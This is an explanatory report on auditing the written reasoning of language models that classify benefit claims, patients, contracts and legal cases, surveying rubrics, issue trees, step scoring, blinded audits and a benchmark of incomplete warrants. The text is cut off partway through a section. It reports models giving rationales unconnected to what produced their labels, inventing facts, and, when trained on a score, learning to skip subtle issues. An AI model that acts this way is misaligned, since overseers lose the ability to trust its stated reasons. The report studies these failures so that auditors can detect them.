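# Auditing the Stated Reasoning of Language Models in High-Stakes Classification: Valid Process and Correct Outcome

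## What does it mean to audit a model's reasoning and not just its answer?

An audit of stated reasoning checks the reasons a language model writes for a decision, separately from the decision itself. Organisations use language models to sort patients by urgency, insurance claims into pay and refuse, contract clauses by risk, and posts into allowed and forbidden. The model gives each item a category, called the label, and can also write out its reasons for choosing it. An auditor can compare the label with the reference label, which is the one that experts, a rule or a later event show to be right. The auditor can also read the reasons and look for mistakes in them.

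Most evaluations check only a model's final label. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish a medical model's "reasoning outcome", the conclusion it reaches, from its "reasoning behaviour", the logic that leads there. They find that evaluations in medicine tend to measure accuracy and related scores, often on questions from medical licensing exams. A model may pick the right option on such an exam for a reason that would lead it to the wrong answer for another patient.

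### Traces, summaries and rationales

Three kinds of text pass under the name of a model's reasoning, and an auditor needs to know which one is on the desk.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 to write long traces. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, writing a trace and then an answer, and the developers adjust the model to make attempts with right answers more likely. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the trace is correct, because the program checks only the answer, and a trace full of errors that leads to the right answer earns the same reward as one without errors.

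OpenAI's o1 hides its reasoning trace from users and sometimes shows them a summary instead, which Kambhampati and colleagues call "sanitized". R1 shows the whole trace, which often runs to pages for a simple problem. An auditor who has only a summary can't check the trace itself. The summary may omit errors that were in the trace or introduce new ones.

The rationale is a short justification that comes with a label. The model may write it before or after settling on the label, and a rationale written afterwards is fitted to a decision already made. People do this too. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had covertly manipulated.

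Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling the trace "reasoning". They accept that models answer better when they write one, but reject the idea that it shows the user how the model is thinking. When R1 writes "aha", they argue, the word does not reflect a sudden realisation. An auditor can leave much of this dispute about what the text reveals of the model open, because a factual error in a rationale, such as the wrong income for a claimant, is an error whatever happened inside the model.

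### One claim, four results

In an invented example, a benefit is payable to anyone whose monthly income is under 1,500 and who has lived in the country for more than 12 months. Students are exempt from the residence condition. The model has to answer "payable" or "not payable". One claimant earns 1,200 a month, arrived 8 months ago and studies full-time. The right label is "payable" because the student exemption applies.

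Reasoning has process validity when the stated facts are true, the model applies the right rules, each step follows, and the steps together support the label. Outcome correctness means only that the label matches the reference label. Either can hold without the other, so there are four possible results, and all four can occur with this one claimant.

| | Right label: payable | Wrong label: not payable |
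|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | "Income of 1,200 is under 1,500. Residence is 8 months, but the claimant is a student, so the residence condition does not apply." | The proof of enrolment never reached the file. "Income of 1,200 is under 1,500. Residence is 8 months. There is no evidence of student status, so the residence condition applies, and the claimant fails it." |
| Invalid reasoning | "Income of 1,200 is under 1,500. Residence is 18 months, which is over 12." | The proof of enrolment is in the file. "Income of 1,200 is under 1,500. Residence is 8 months, which is not over 12, so the claimant fails the residence condition." |

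An audit that checks only labels would miss the misreading of 8 months as 18, because the claimant is a student and is due the benefit anyway. She gets her money, so nobody complains. But the same mistake about a newcomer who is not a student would lead to paying a benefit that is not due.

The two refusals are harder to tell apart because they read almost alike. The model overlooked a document in one case and never received it in the other. An auditor who sees the rationale without the file cannot say which refusal is valid.

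Cases can fall in the top right cell because the reasoning being audited is often not strict deduction, where a valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. To function, a benefits office needs to go by default from "there is no evidence that she is a student" to "she is not a student", and that default can be wrong. Medicine relies on even looser steps, so a doctor can reason well and still be wrong about the patient. Sim and Chen distinguish deduction from abduction, which infers the most likely explanation of what the doctor sees, for instance a possible aneurysm or stroke from raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea.

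Even the example of deduction depends on an unstated rule that is false. The argument is that a patient has no brain aneurysm because a scan shows no bleeding or swelling. This assumes that every aneurysm causes bleeding or swelling, but an aneurysm that has not burst does not bleed. Much of judging validity is finding unstated rules like this one. Researchers have to measure separately how often valid reasoning and correct labels occur together in real models.

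### Compliance, faithfulness and plausibility

Auditors also use three other standards, and it is easy to take one for another.

Reasoning is compliant when it passes the audit's checklist. Suppose the benefits office requires every rationale to compare income with the limit, address the residence requirement or an exemption from it, and cite the paragraph of the rules. The model rationale in the top left cell is valid and its label is right, but it fails the checklist because it cites no paragraph. The 18-month rationale would pass if someone added a paragraph number, unless the checklist also required the reviewer to check the date of arrival in the file.

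Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasons reflect what actually produced the label. Suppose a caseworker leaves the note "looks fine to me" in a file, and the model answers "payable" whenever a file contains such a note. It then writes a sound rationale about income and student status. Every statement is true and the label is correct, but the stated reasons played no part in producing it. Rereading the rationale would not reveal this, but a test such as removing the note and checking whether the label changes could. A mistaken rationale can also be fully faithful, as when the model answers "payable" because it wrongly took the residence to be 18 months, and gives that as its reason.

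Plausibility is whether a reader finds the reasons convincing, so it depends on the reader as much as on the text. A reviewer who doesn't know about the student exemption will doubt the sound rationale and accept the 18-month one. Wang's paper is about plausibility in a neighbouring field, where researchers use language models to explain people's decisions. Wang argues that predicting a choice, writing a sensible rationale for it and explaining it are three separate claims, and that each needs its own evidence. A system can do the first two by being "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator", with a story that has no connection to what produced the choice. Wang argues that before researchers claim a model explains choices, they should run tests that such a narrator would fail. They could compare the model's own traces with rationales written afterwards for the same choices,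 or swap the outcome and check whether the explanation stays aligned.

None of the five properties guarantees another, and the benefit claim is enough to prove it. Each of these versions can lack one property while having the other four:

- with the proof of enrolment missing from the file, only correctness fails;
- with 8 months misread as 18, only validity fails;
- with no paragraph number in the sound rationale, only compliance fails;
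- with the caseworker's note deciding the matter, only faithfulness fails;
- with a reviewer who does not know the exemption, only plausibility fails.

Having four of them does not guarantee the fifth, so an auditor who reports only that a model's reasoning is "good" has not made a definite claim.

### Legal duties to give reasons

When a decision goes against someone, they need something specific to contest, and in several fields the law requires the decision-maker to provide it. When a US lender refuses credit, its reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" under the federal Regulation B, quoted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022). Changes to the regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, but those listed in Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the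 discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the duty to state reasons. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which also covers public benefits, gives people a plain explanation within 30 days of an adverse result and a way to request human review, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The law is not yet in force. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for both Colorado's law and California's rules, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the company x.AI might delay Colorado's. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on certain high-risk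 systems, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, but as of December 2026 this right has little practical effect. In July the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028. Article 86 itself was not postponed, but European Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), from when the change was still a proposal, explain that the article has no practical effect as long as no system legally counts as high-risk.

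The law mainly requires faithfulness. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even when their link to creditworthiness is unclear. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it but need not explain how or why it counted. A lender can therefore satisfy this rule with a reason that makes little sense.

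The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, required more in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which personal data were used and how. It suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, and held that handing over an algorithm is not enough. This requirement is awkward for language models because a model can easily produce a clear explanation, but a reader can't tell from the explanation whether it describes what was "actually applied".

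### How classification differs from mathematics

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, especially mathematics. Lessons from that training apply only partly to benefit claims and triage.

The first difference is that a model with defective reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance when there are fewer possible answers. It will pick the right one of two labels half the time, but will almost never hit the right whole number from 0 to 999. Suppose that 60% of a model's rationales are valid and lead to the right answer, and that the other 40% are defective and amount to a guess among *k* equally likely answers. Accuracy is then 0.6 + 0.4/*k*. With a thousand possible answers, accuracy is barely above 60%, and fewer than one in a thousand right answers rests on defective reasoning. With two labels, accuracy is 80%, and a quarter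 of the right answers rest on defective reasoning.

This problem is worse when most cases have the same correct label. Suppose nine claims in ten are payable and the defective rationales all conclude "payable" regardless of the facts. The model now scores 96%, but more than a third of its correct labels come from defective rationales. Mistakes can also go unnoticed when a rule has several conditions. If an income of 2,000 a month is enough to disqualify someone from a benefit, the model can get her residence and student status wrong and still give the correct label.

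Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. If the office wrongly refuses the student, she may miss her rent. If it pays someone who earns 1,600, it can try to get the money back. The difference is far greater in triage, where sending a healthy person to hospital wastes an evening, but sending home someone who is having a heart attack can kill them. An auditor can use the stated reasons to see which kind of mistake to expect, which the accuracy score doesn't show. If the rationales never mention the student exemption, the auditor knows that the resulting errors will all be refusals of students.

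Benefit rules, unlike mathematical proofs, often leave their terms undefined. For example, it is unclear whether an evening course of six hours a week makes someone a student, or whether regular gifts from a parent count as income. Two competent officials can reasonably disagree about either question, so an auditor who marks one official's argument invalid is taking a side on what the rule means.

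The reference label has the same weakness. Where no rule or later event settles the matter, the label usually comes from a panel of experts. If five officials vote three to two that the evening student does not qualify, the answer key records "not payable" and omits the two dissenting votes. A model that agrees with the dissenters is marked wrong, though its reasoning may be as good as the majority's. An auditor who keeps the vote counts can at least report such cases separately.

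## How can the validity of written reasoning be checked?

Checking a rationale is harder than comparing a label with the reference label, because two sound rationales for the same benefit claim can differ in every sentence. Researchers have therefore tried several other standards: lists of features of good reasoning, a court's reasoning in the same case, marks on individual steps, rules about the format of the text, and the facts of the case alone.

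### Expert rubrics

Medical teachers had this problem before language models existed. Trainee doctors write a note when they admit a patient, and their supervisors need to judge how well the note explains the trainee's thinking. For this purpose Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, revised an older rubric into R-IDEA, which gives a note up to ten points:

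- up to four for the summary, one each for risk factors, main complaint, time course and precise medical terms;
- up to two for the list of possible diagnoses, with full marks only if the list is explicit and ranked;
- up to two for explaining the leading diagnosis, one for each objective finding the note cites;
- up to two for explaining an alternative diagnosis, counted in the same way.

Raters agree well because they mostly count things. Agreement is usually measured by the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. Three doctors who scored the same 50 notes with R-IDEA reached 0.84. With the older rubric, which describes its marks less exactly, the figure was 0.55, though on only 15 notes. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025), a later study at two medical schools,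 found agreement of 0.77 to 0.84 on the parts of R-IDEA that deal with diagnoses and explanations.

They also trained language models to apply those parts. The best model at New York University identified notes that had full marks for explanation with an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best figure at the University of Cincinnati was 0.75, and the models did not predict several of the lower marks well enough to be usable.

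However, R-IDEA does not score whether a note's reasoning is accurate. This is a serious gap, because a rater without the patient's chart will give a point for an invented blood test. The doctors who developed R-IDEA did not have the patients' full charts, so they scored only whether a note demonstrated reasoning. They expected supervisors to check both the reasoning and its accuracy in practice.

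A model that writes thorough notes can get full marks on R-IDEA, a rubric that scores written clinical reasoning out of ten. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview got a perfect score in 78 of 80 cases, compared with 28 for senior doctors and 16 for trainees. When nearly every note gets a ten, the rubric can't separate good models from better ones. The result also doesn't establish that the model reasoned better than the senior doctors, because a doctor who sees no need to write out alternative diagnoses loses points. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* notes that neither R-IDEA nor a diagnosis's rank in the list of candidates measures how well the patient's findings fit that diagnosis.

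Doctors agree much less when the question is broad. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (2025), Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues showed doctors different models' answers to the same clinical task, unlabeled and in random order. The doctors chose the better answer on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, and could also call the answers equal or reject them all. On factuality, agreement between individual doctors ranged from −0.10 to 0.14, depending on the formula. Yet when the doctors repeated the task two weeks later, they kept about 83% of their choices. Each doctor seems to have had a fairly stable standard that differed from the others'. The answers may also often have been about equally accurate, which would leave little to agree on.

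CLEVER is a weak tool for auditing reasoning because the doctors compare whole answers and do not mark where an answer goes wrong. The doctors preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o by 47% to 25% on the factuality of summaries, but this headline result needs some caution because the company that makes the medical model ran the study.

### Court judgments as a reference

Judges must write down which issues mattered in a case and how they resolved each one. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into references for checking a model's reasoning trace. They excluded cases where the judge had discretion over the result, such as the length of a prison sentence.

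A language model first extracts the facts from the judgment and writes them up as a case description. It then arranges the issues as a tree, and a second pass corrects common mistakes. The top of the tree is the claim, for instance that an insurer must pay out for a death. The next level is whether the contract covers the death, and the level below that contains the conditions for cover, namely that the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. Each issue includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. The researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand.

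The model under test receives only the facts and the claim. It writes a trace and predicts the court's order. A judge model (a language model used for grading) then checks the trace against each issue in the tree. For a tree with *N* issues below the top, the trace earns 2/*N* points for each issue it mentions and another 3/*N* if it also reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. A correct final order earns 5 points, for a maximum of 10.

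The total score combines the correctness of the outcome with the quality of the reasoning, and an auditor who wants to assess reasoning should report the two separately. In the insurance case with four issues, the court dismissed the claim because the death had no external cause. One trace says only that the contract does not cover the death and that the court will dismiss the claim. It gets 5 points for the order and 1.25 for the one issue it discusses, for a total of 6.25. Another trace discusses all four issues but wrongly concludes that the cause was external, so it also gets the question of cover and the order wrong. It gets 2 points for discussing every issue and 1.5 for the two it got right, for a total of 3.5. Without the points for the order, the second trace would rank higher, with 3.5 points to 1.25.

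Lawyers find the trees easy to apply. Two groups of lawyers scored answers to 44 problems and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and 0.67 is a common minimum. The stronger judge models reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers. Their errors were mostly too generous, as they accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but different. The judge models also agreed with each other more when they used the trees than when they scored the whole trace from 0 to 10, even though they were given the full judgment for the 0 to 10 score.

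The trees are good at exposing omissions, which free reading tends to miss. One model, EXAONE 3.5, never listed the three conditions for an insured accident and gave irrelevant analysis instead. However, when Lee and colleagues trained a small model with the score as its reward, its conclusions became more accurate but it covered fewer issues. They suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues because a wrong conclusion on one issue does more damage further up the tree than omitting the issue does.

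The method can miss false steps. A trace earns the points for an issue if its conclusion matches the court's, whatever argument led there, so the method mostly checks outcomes issue by issue. An invented precedent doesn't lower the score, because there are no deductions and Lee and colleagues chose not to check citations. They had found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers for the same point of law, and any one judgment cites only one or two of them. A trace also gets no credit for a good argument that the court never considered.

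### Scoring each step

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Work on mathematics by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) made process supervision prominent. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) cites both for the finding that process supervision can outperform outcome supervision.

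A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. In the basic version, people mark the steps of many worked solutions as right or wrong, and developers train the model to predict those marks. An auditor can then run the model on a new solution and look for the step where the score drops. This works well for finding false steps but poorly for finding omissions, because a missing step has no text to score and the gap is noticeable only if a later step visibly lacks support.

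Marking steps by hand is slow, so developers often automate it. A program takes a solution up to a certain step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how many of the final answers are correct. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, note that process reward models typically rely on this kind of search, which takes a lot of computation, and that developers often build them for a single domain such as mathematics.

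This shortcut is unreliable for classification with two labels, because the chance of reaching the right label is a poor measure of whether a step is valid. The student in the earlier example has 8 months' residence but is exempt from the residence condition, so the right label is "payable". If a rationale begins with the false statement "Residence is 18 months", nearly every continuation will end in "payable". If it begins with the true statement "Residence is 8 months", some continuations will overlook the exemption and end in "not payable", so the true step will score lower than the false one.

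Process reward models were still domain-specific in 2026. Yue and Qu conclude that checking geometry solutions requires formal proof checking or process models made specifically for geometry, even though geometry is a branch of mathematics. They trained their own scoring model only to predict whether the final number is right, and they warn against using its score to judge the derivation. Auditors of medical or legal reasoning should ask whether a scoring model was trained on marked steps or on answers.

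### Reasoning in a fixed format

Ordinary prose is hard for a program to check. Leng and colleagues therefore trained a small model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to write its reasoning as a series of named steps, each with its inputs and outputs. The text looks like a program's log, although no computer could run it. It might record that the model listed the rules, looked up a patient's heart rate, converted the units, applied a rule and added a point to the score.

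They tested the model on medical calculations. Some apply a formula to values in a patient's notes, while others add up points under a set of rules. The SIRS score, for example, counts how many of four signs of body-wide inflammation a patient has. In one of their illustrations, a reasoning trace uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips another and never checks the units for a third, but still arrives at the right score.

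The format did not cost accuracy. The model got 83.6% of the formula tasks and 43.2% of the rule tasks right, against 75.9% and 38.4% for a version trained in the same way on ordinary prose. Its advantage for auditors is that simple code can now query the trace. If the model listed four rules but the trace has only three steps that apply a rule, it skipped one. The researchers wrote such checks by hand and compared the model's accuracy on traces that failed and passed:

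| Task and check | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: the points add up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Rules: one step applies each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: one step looks up data for each rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Formulas: the arithmetic is exact | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

Accuracy drops by more than half when a model skips a rule. The arithmetic check on formulas flagged about half of all traces, but its flags did not indicate whether the answer was correct. The check requires exact equality, while the benchmark accepts answers within a margin, so many of the flagged errors may just be rounding.

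As the last column shows, traces on the rule tasks that passed any one of these checks were still wrong more than half the time, so passing a check does not certify that the answer is correct. The code can detect that the model applied a rule, but not whether it applied the rule correctly or took the right number from the notes. An untrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, shown two examples of the format, had one step for applying each rule in more than 98% of its traces on these tasks, but got 31% of the answers right. Leng and colleagues compare their checks to software tests, which can all pass while the program still has a bug that nobody tested for.

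Writing checks for every task takes work. A typicality model doesn't need them. It learns which patterns of steps are common and flags traces that look unusual, using only the names of the steps, such as "look up data, convert units, apply rule, add point", and not their content. A simple version counts how often each name occurs, while more complex ones estimate how likely each name is given the names before it. None of these versions requires information about which answers are right.

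The researchers sorted the traces by typicality and compared the top third with the bottom third. With one of the complex versions, the model was right on 97% of the most typical formula traces and 72% of the least typical. With the simple count, the figures were 95% and 72% on the formula traces, and 57% and 32% on the rule tasks. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from how many steps of each kind a trace has, and little from their order.

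However, an unusual trace can still be right. When the researchers applied the method to Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule tasks, the most typical traces were right less often than the least typical (33% versus 47% in one version), though the difference was not statistically significant. The model got only 38.7% of these tasks right, and when most traces are wrong, a typical trace may well contain a common mistake. The method would also miss the error in the benefit rationale that has 18 months instead of 8, because misreading a number doesn't change the pattern of steps.

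Code can check much more of a model's reasoning if it can solve the task itself. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, gave models eight computational tasks, such as counting the elements in a string, and required them to write each step in a fixed notation. A program generated the correct trace and compared the model's trace with it, so skipped steps counted as errors, as did false ones.

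Skipped steps can stay hidden if an auditor looks only at answers. Suppose a model searches a tree of possibilities that is *d* levels deep and needs to find any one of *m* solutions. If *q* is its chance of exploring the branch it needs at a given fork, its chance of finding a solution is 1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*. If the model skips one branch in ten and there are eight solutions, this chance is 99.98% at a depth of 5, 69% at a depth of 20 and 12% at a depth of 40. The model therefore looks perfect on easy test cases. Checking the trace would reveal the skipped branches much earlier, but only for tasks with a standard procedure that a program can carry out, which rules out most triage and most legal disputes.

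### Blinded audits

Many expert reviews let the reviewer see the right answer. In *ClinicRealm*, for example, experts could see the true label while they rated a model's explanations for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Seeing the label helps reviewers spot what the model missed, but it may also make them forgive weak reasoning behind a correct prediction and look harder for faults behind a wrong one. Their ratings would then partly reflect whether the prediction was correct.

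In their geometry study, Yue and Qu had a small model attempt each problem 16 times, and audited 195 problems on which at least one attempt gave the right number. For each problem, they picked one trace with the right answer and one with a convincing wrong answer. A critic, GPT-5.4, then graded each trace separately. They gave it the problem, the given conditions and the trace, but not the correct answer, the other trace or any score. They instructed it to grade the solution without solving the problem again, to compare every step with the given conditions, and to name the first step that lacked support. It could label a trace supported, refuted or uncertain.

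The critic judged only 12 of the 195 traces with right answers to be supported. It refuted 181 and was uncertain about two. Common faults included relations the model had made up and theorems applied when their conditions were not met.

The critic also refuted all 195 traces with wrong answers, which is a good sign because a wrong number in geometry always means a faulty derivation. But a critic that refuted everything would do the same, and this one refuted 96% of all traces. The result therefore depends on whether the 181 refutations were justified. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they examined, but only eight were refutations, too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 30%. A second model agreed with the critic on 33 of 34 verdicts.

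Yue and Qu identify one likely source of unfair refutations. In about 12% of all refutations, the disputed step relied on a feature of the figure that the written conditions did not fully settle. If all of these refutations were mistaken, and the same share applied to traces with right answers, the proportion of supported traces would rise from 6% to about 17%, and most would still be defective. This finding should not be generalized to the leading models of 2026, because the model that wrote the solutions has 7 billion parameters and answers 24% of these problems correctly on a single attempt. The 6% is also not an estimate for that model's solutions in general, because the researchers selected the traces for the audit.

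An audit like this needs no reference answer, which makes it attractive for decisions whose correct label is not yet known. However, it needs all the premises. In geometry these fit on a page, but a critic auditing a benefit decision needs the claimant's file, the rules, and the defaults the office accepts. The defaults must be included because each would count as a gap in the reasoning by the standards of geometry.

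### Costs and blind spots

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Catches omissions? | Catches false steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-IDEA | Trained raters | An expert reads every note | Yes, if the rubric lists the element | Only if the rater also checks the chart |
| Legal issue tree | A judgment in the same case | Building the tree, then grading every issue | Yes, for issues the court addressed | Only wrong conclusions on those issues |
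| Process reward model | Marked steps or known answers for training | Human marking or repeated search | Rarely | Yes, within its domain |
| Format checks | A model that writes in the format | Writing checks for each task | Yes, skipped steps | Mainly arithmetic |
| Typicality model | A collection of traces in the format | Very little | Sometimes | Not if the pattern of steps looks normal |
| Blinded audit | The full case materials | A strong model reads every trace, and experts check a sample | Yes, if the gap leaves a step unsupported | Yes |

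A benefits office would do best to combine format checks with blinded audits. Format checks take so little computation that the office can run them on every decision, and they are much more effective if the code can also read the file. If the model has to state the date of arrival as a separate entry, a program can compare it with the record and catch the 18-month error. No such program can judge whether an evening course makes someone a student. For questions like that, the office can run blinded audits on a sample of decisions, and it should have people check many of the refutations as well as the approvals.

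## How often does a correct label rest on defective reasons?

Published estimates of how often a correct answer rests on defective reasoning range from under 10% to more than 75%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from what each team counts as a defect. Yue and Qu found faults in the reasoning behind nearly all the correct answers in their geometry audit, but those answers came from one small model and a selected set of problems.

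*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for decisions under written rules. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's word "warrant" for the stated support that links rules and evidence to a decision, and measures how often a model gives the right label with an incomplete warrant.

### Four tasks and a hidden reference

In each case a model receives a question, some facts and some rules, and has to choose a label. The cases come from four existing datasets:

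- Policy: for example, whether a buyer can reclaim value added tax on a computer for private use.
- Contract: whether a contract satisfies a list of two to six conditions, such as one about returning or destroying documents.
- Regulation: whether someone qualifies under an administrative rule with one to seven conditions.
- Transaction: whether a deal between basketball teams complies with the NBA's collective bargaining agreement.

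The basic version gives the model only the relevant passages. The researchers also made two other versions for contracts and transactions, one with misleadingly similar passages mixed in and one with long excerpts from the original document. Each of six models answered all 904 prompts 16 times, which produced 86,784 responses.

Grading takes two stages. First, another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the reasoning trace and lists the claims in it: which conditions the trace judges, on what evidence, under which rule, and how the judgements add up to a decision. It sees the case and a neutral list of conditions but, as in a blinded audit, not the reference answers. It doesn't see the label the model finally submitted either. Then an ordinary program compares the list with a reference warrant, a record of what a full justification of that decision has to contain. It runs five checks:

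1. Rule use: each judgement about a condition relies on the rule that governs it.
2. Condition: the trace contains a judgement on every required condition, and each judgement is right.
3. Evidence: the facts of the case support those judgements.
4. Aggregation: the trace combines all the required judgements in the way the rules prescribe, and the result agrees with the submitted label.
5. Outcome: the submitted label is right.

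A warrant is complete only if it passes all five checks. The benefits rationale that lists the student's residence as 18 months instead of 8 would fail the condition check because it treats the residence condition as met.

The main measure is the correct-answer warrant gap. Let *W* be 1 for a complete warrant and 0 for an incomplete one, and let *C* be 1 if the first stage managed to extract the claims. Then:

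gap = P(*W* = 0 | the label is correct and *C* = 1)

The gap is the share of correct answers whose warrant is incomplete, excluding the few responses (at most 1% for any model) that the extraction could not handle. It is not accuracy minus completeness. If a model gets 80 out of 100 labels right and 60 of those 80 have complete warrants, the gap is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

### Results for six models

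| Model | Correct labels | Complete warrants | Gap | Gap without the aggregation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
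| Mean | 69.4% | 45.2% | 40.2% | 35.7% |

The two DeepSeek models, which are poor at these tasks, account for much of the 40.2% mean. Guessing at random among two or three labels would be right roughly 40% of the time. The smaller DeepSeek model barely beats that, so its correct answers are unlikely to come with good reasons. The Qwen results are more worrying because the larger model is about four percentage points more accurate than the smaller one, yet its gap is almost the same, and a quarter of its correct answers still rest on defective reasons. All six models are fairly small and have downloadable weights, so the gap for the strongest models of late 2026 is unknown.

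Zhao and colleagues compared versions of the same cases and found that the share of complete warrants was 6.7 percentage points lower with long excerpts than with only the relevant passages. Adding misleadingly similar passages barely changed that share.

Among correct answers with incomplete warrants, 44.5% failed on rule use, 41.6% on aggregation, 33.9% on evidence and 32.3% on conditions. The percentages add up to more than 100% because over a third of these answers failed at least two of the four checks. Nearly a third failed only on rule use, but wrong or missing judgements about conditions hardly ever occurred without another failure.

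### Incomplete is not the same as wrong

A warrant can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. Two responses from the benchmark have correct labels, but their warrants fail in very different ways.

The first concerns a contract with three conditions, where the label is "negative" if the contract contradicts any one of them. The model correctly judged that the contract satisfied one condition, did not settle another and contradicted the third. It then concluded that the label was "negative" because the contract contradicted one condition. This argument is valid, but the program marked the warrant incomplete because the final step did not mention the other two conditions.

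The second concerns a rule under which a person qualifies if a parent received treatment and was likely to be discharged from the army for a disability. The file records only that the father served in the army and lost a leg. The model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged", but nothing in the file establishes that a discharge was likely. Its label, "insufficient evidence", was still right because the file also had no information about treatment. Making up a fact in this way could produce a wrong decision with a different file.

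Zhao and colleagues concede the point about the contract, acknowledging that their standard is stricter than a minimal sufficient proof and that a valid short argument can fail it. When they removed the aggregation check to see how much this matters, the mean gap fell only from 40.2% to 35.7%.

This answers only part of the objection. The relaxed gap still includes the condition check, which a model will fail if it finds one decisive condition and never discusses the rest. Such cases seem to be uncommon, though. Of 4,187 correct responses with incomplete warrants, 391 left out a required condition, while 1,237 (about 30%) contained a wrong judgement. Applying that 30% to the mean gap gives roughly 12% of all correct answers, which is imprecise because the counts and the mean weight the tasks differently. I would treat 12% as a lower bound for reasoning that is wrong and not just brief. The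 failures on rule use and evidence probably include more wrong reasoning, but a trace can fail there either by relying on the wrong rule or by not mentioning the right one.

The models may also have had the full justification available but left part of it out of their answers. The original instructions told them to cite the rules and evidence they used and nothing else, which did not encourage full coverage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an explicit request to assess every condition and every applicable rule, including those that no longer affected the decision. The mean gap fell from 40.1% to 38.1% with free-form answers and to 38.8% with fixed fields, though it rose for the larger DeepSeek model. Accuracy hardly changed. If such omissions were the main cause of the gap, the request should have reduced it far more, unless the models largely ignored the request.

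Whether full coverage is worth demanding depends on what the reasons are for. Suppose a claimant earns too much for a benefit and has also not lived in the country long enough. Her income alone justifies the refusal, but a letter that mentions only her income is a bad explanation for her, because she may cut her hours, reapply and be refused again. A US lender, however, has to give only the principal reasons for refusing credit, so a complete warrant in the benchmark's sense would go beyond that duty.

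The labels seem fairly reliable. Three senior legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label 87% of the time. Agreement was 98% for contracts and lowest for basketball transactions, at 79%. Using the human labels instead changed the gap for each task by less than two percentage points. However, the reviewers could see the reference warrant and applied the same standard as the program, so their agreement supports how the program applies the standard but doesn't show whether the standard is right.

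### Automated graders rarely notice

If a quarter or more of correct answers have incomplete warrants, an organisation would want software that finds those answers without a reference warrant, which new cases will not have. Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen existing evaluators. Fifteen were judge models, which received a rubric stating that every required condition counts even when one finding settles the matter. The other three were reward models, which give a whole response a single score.

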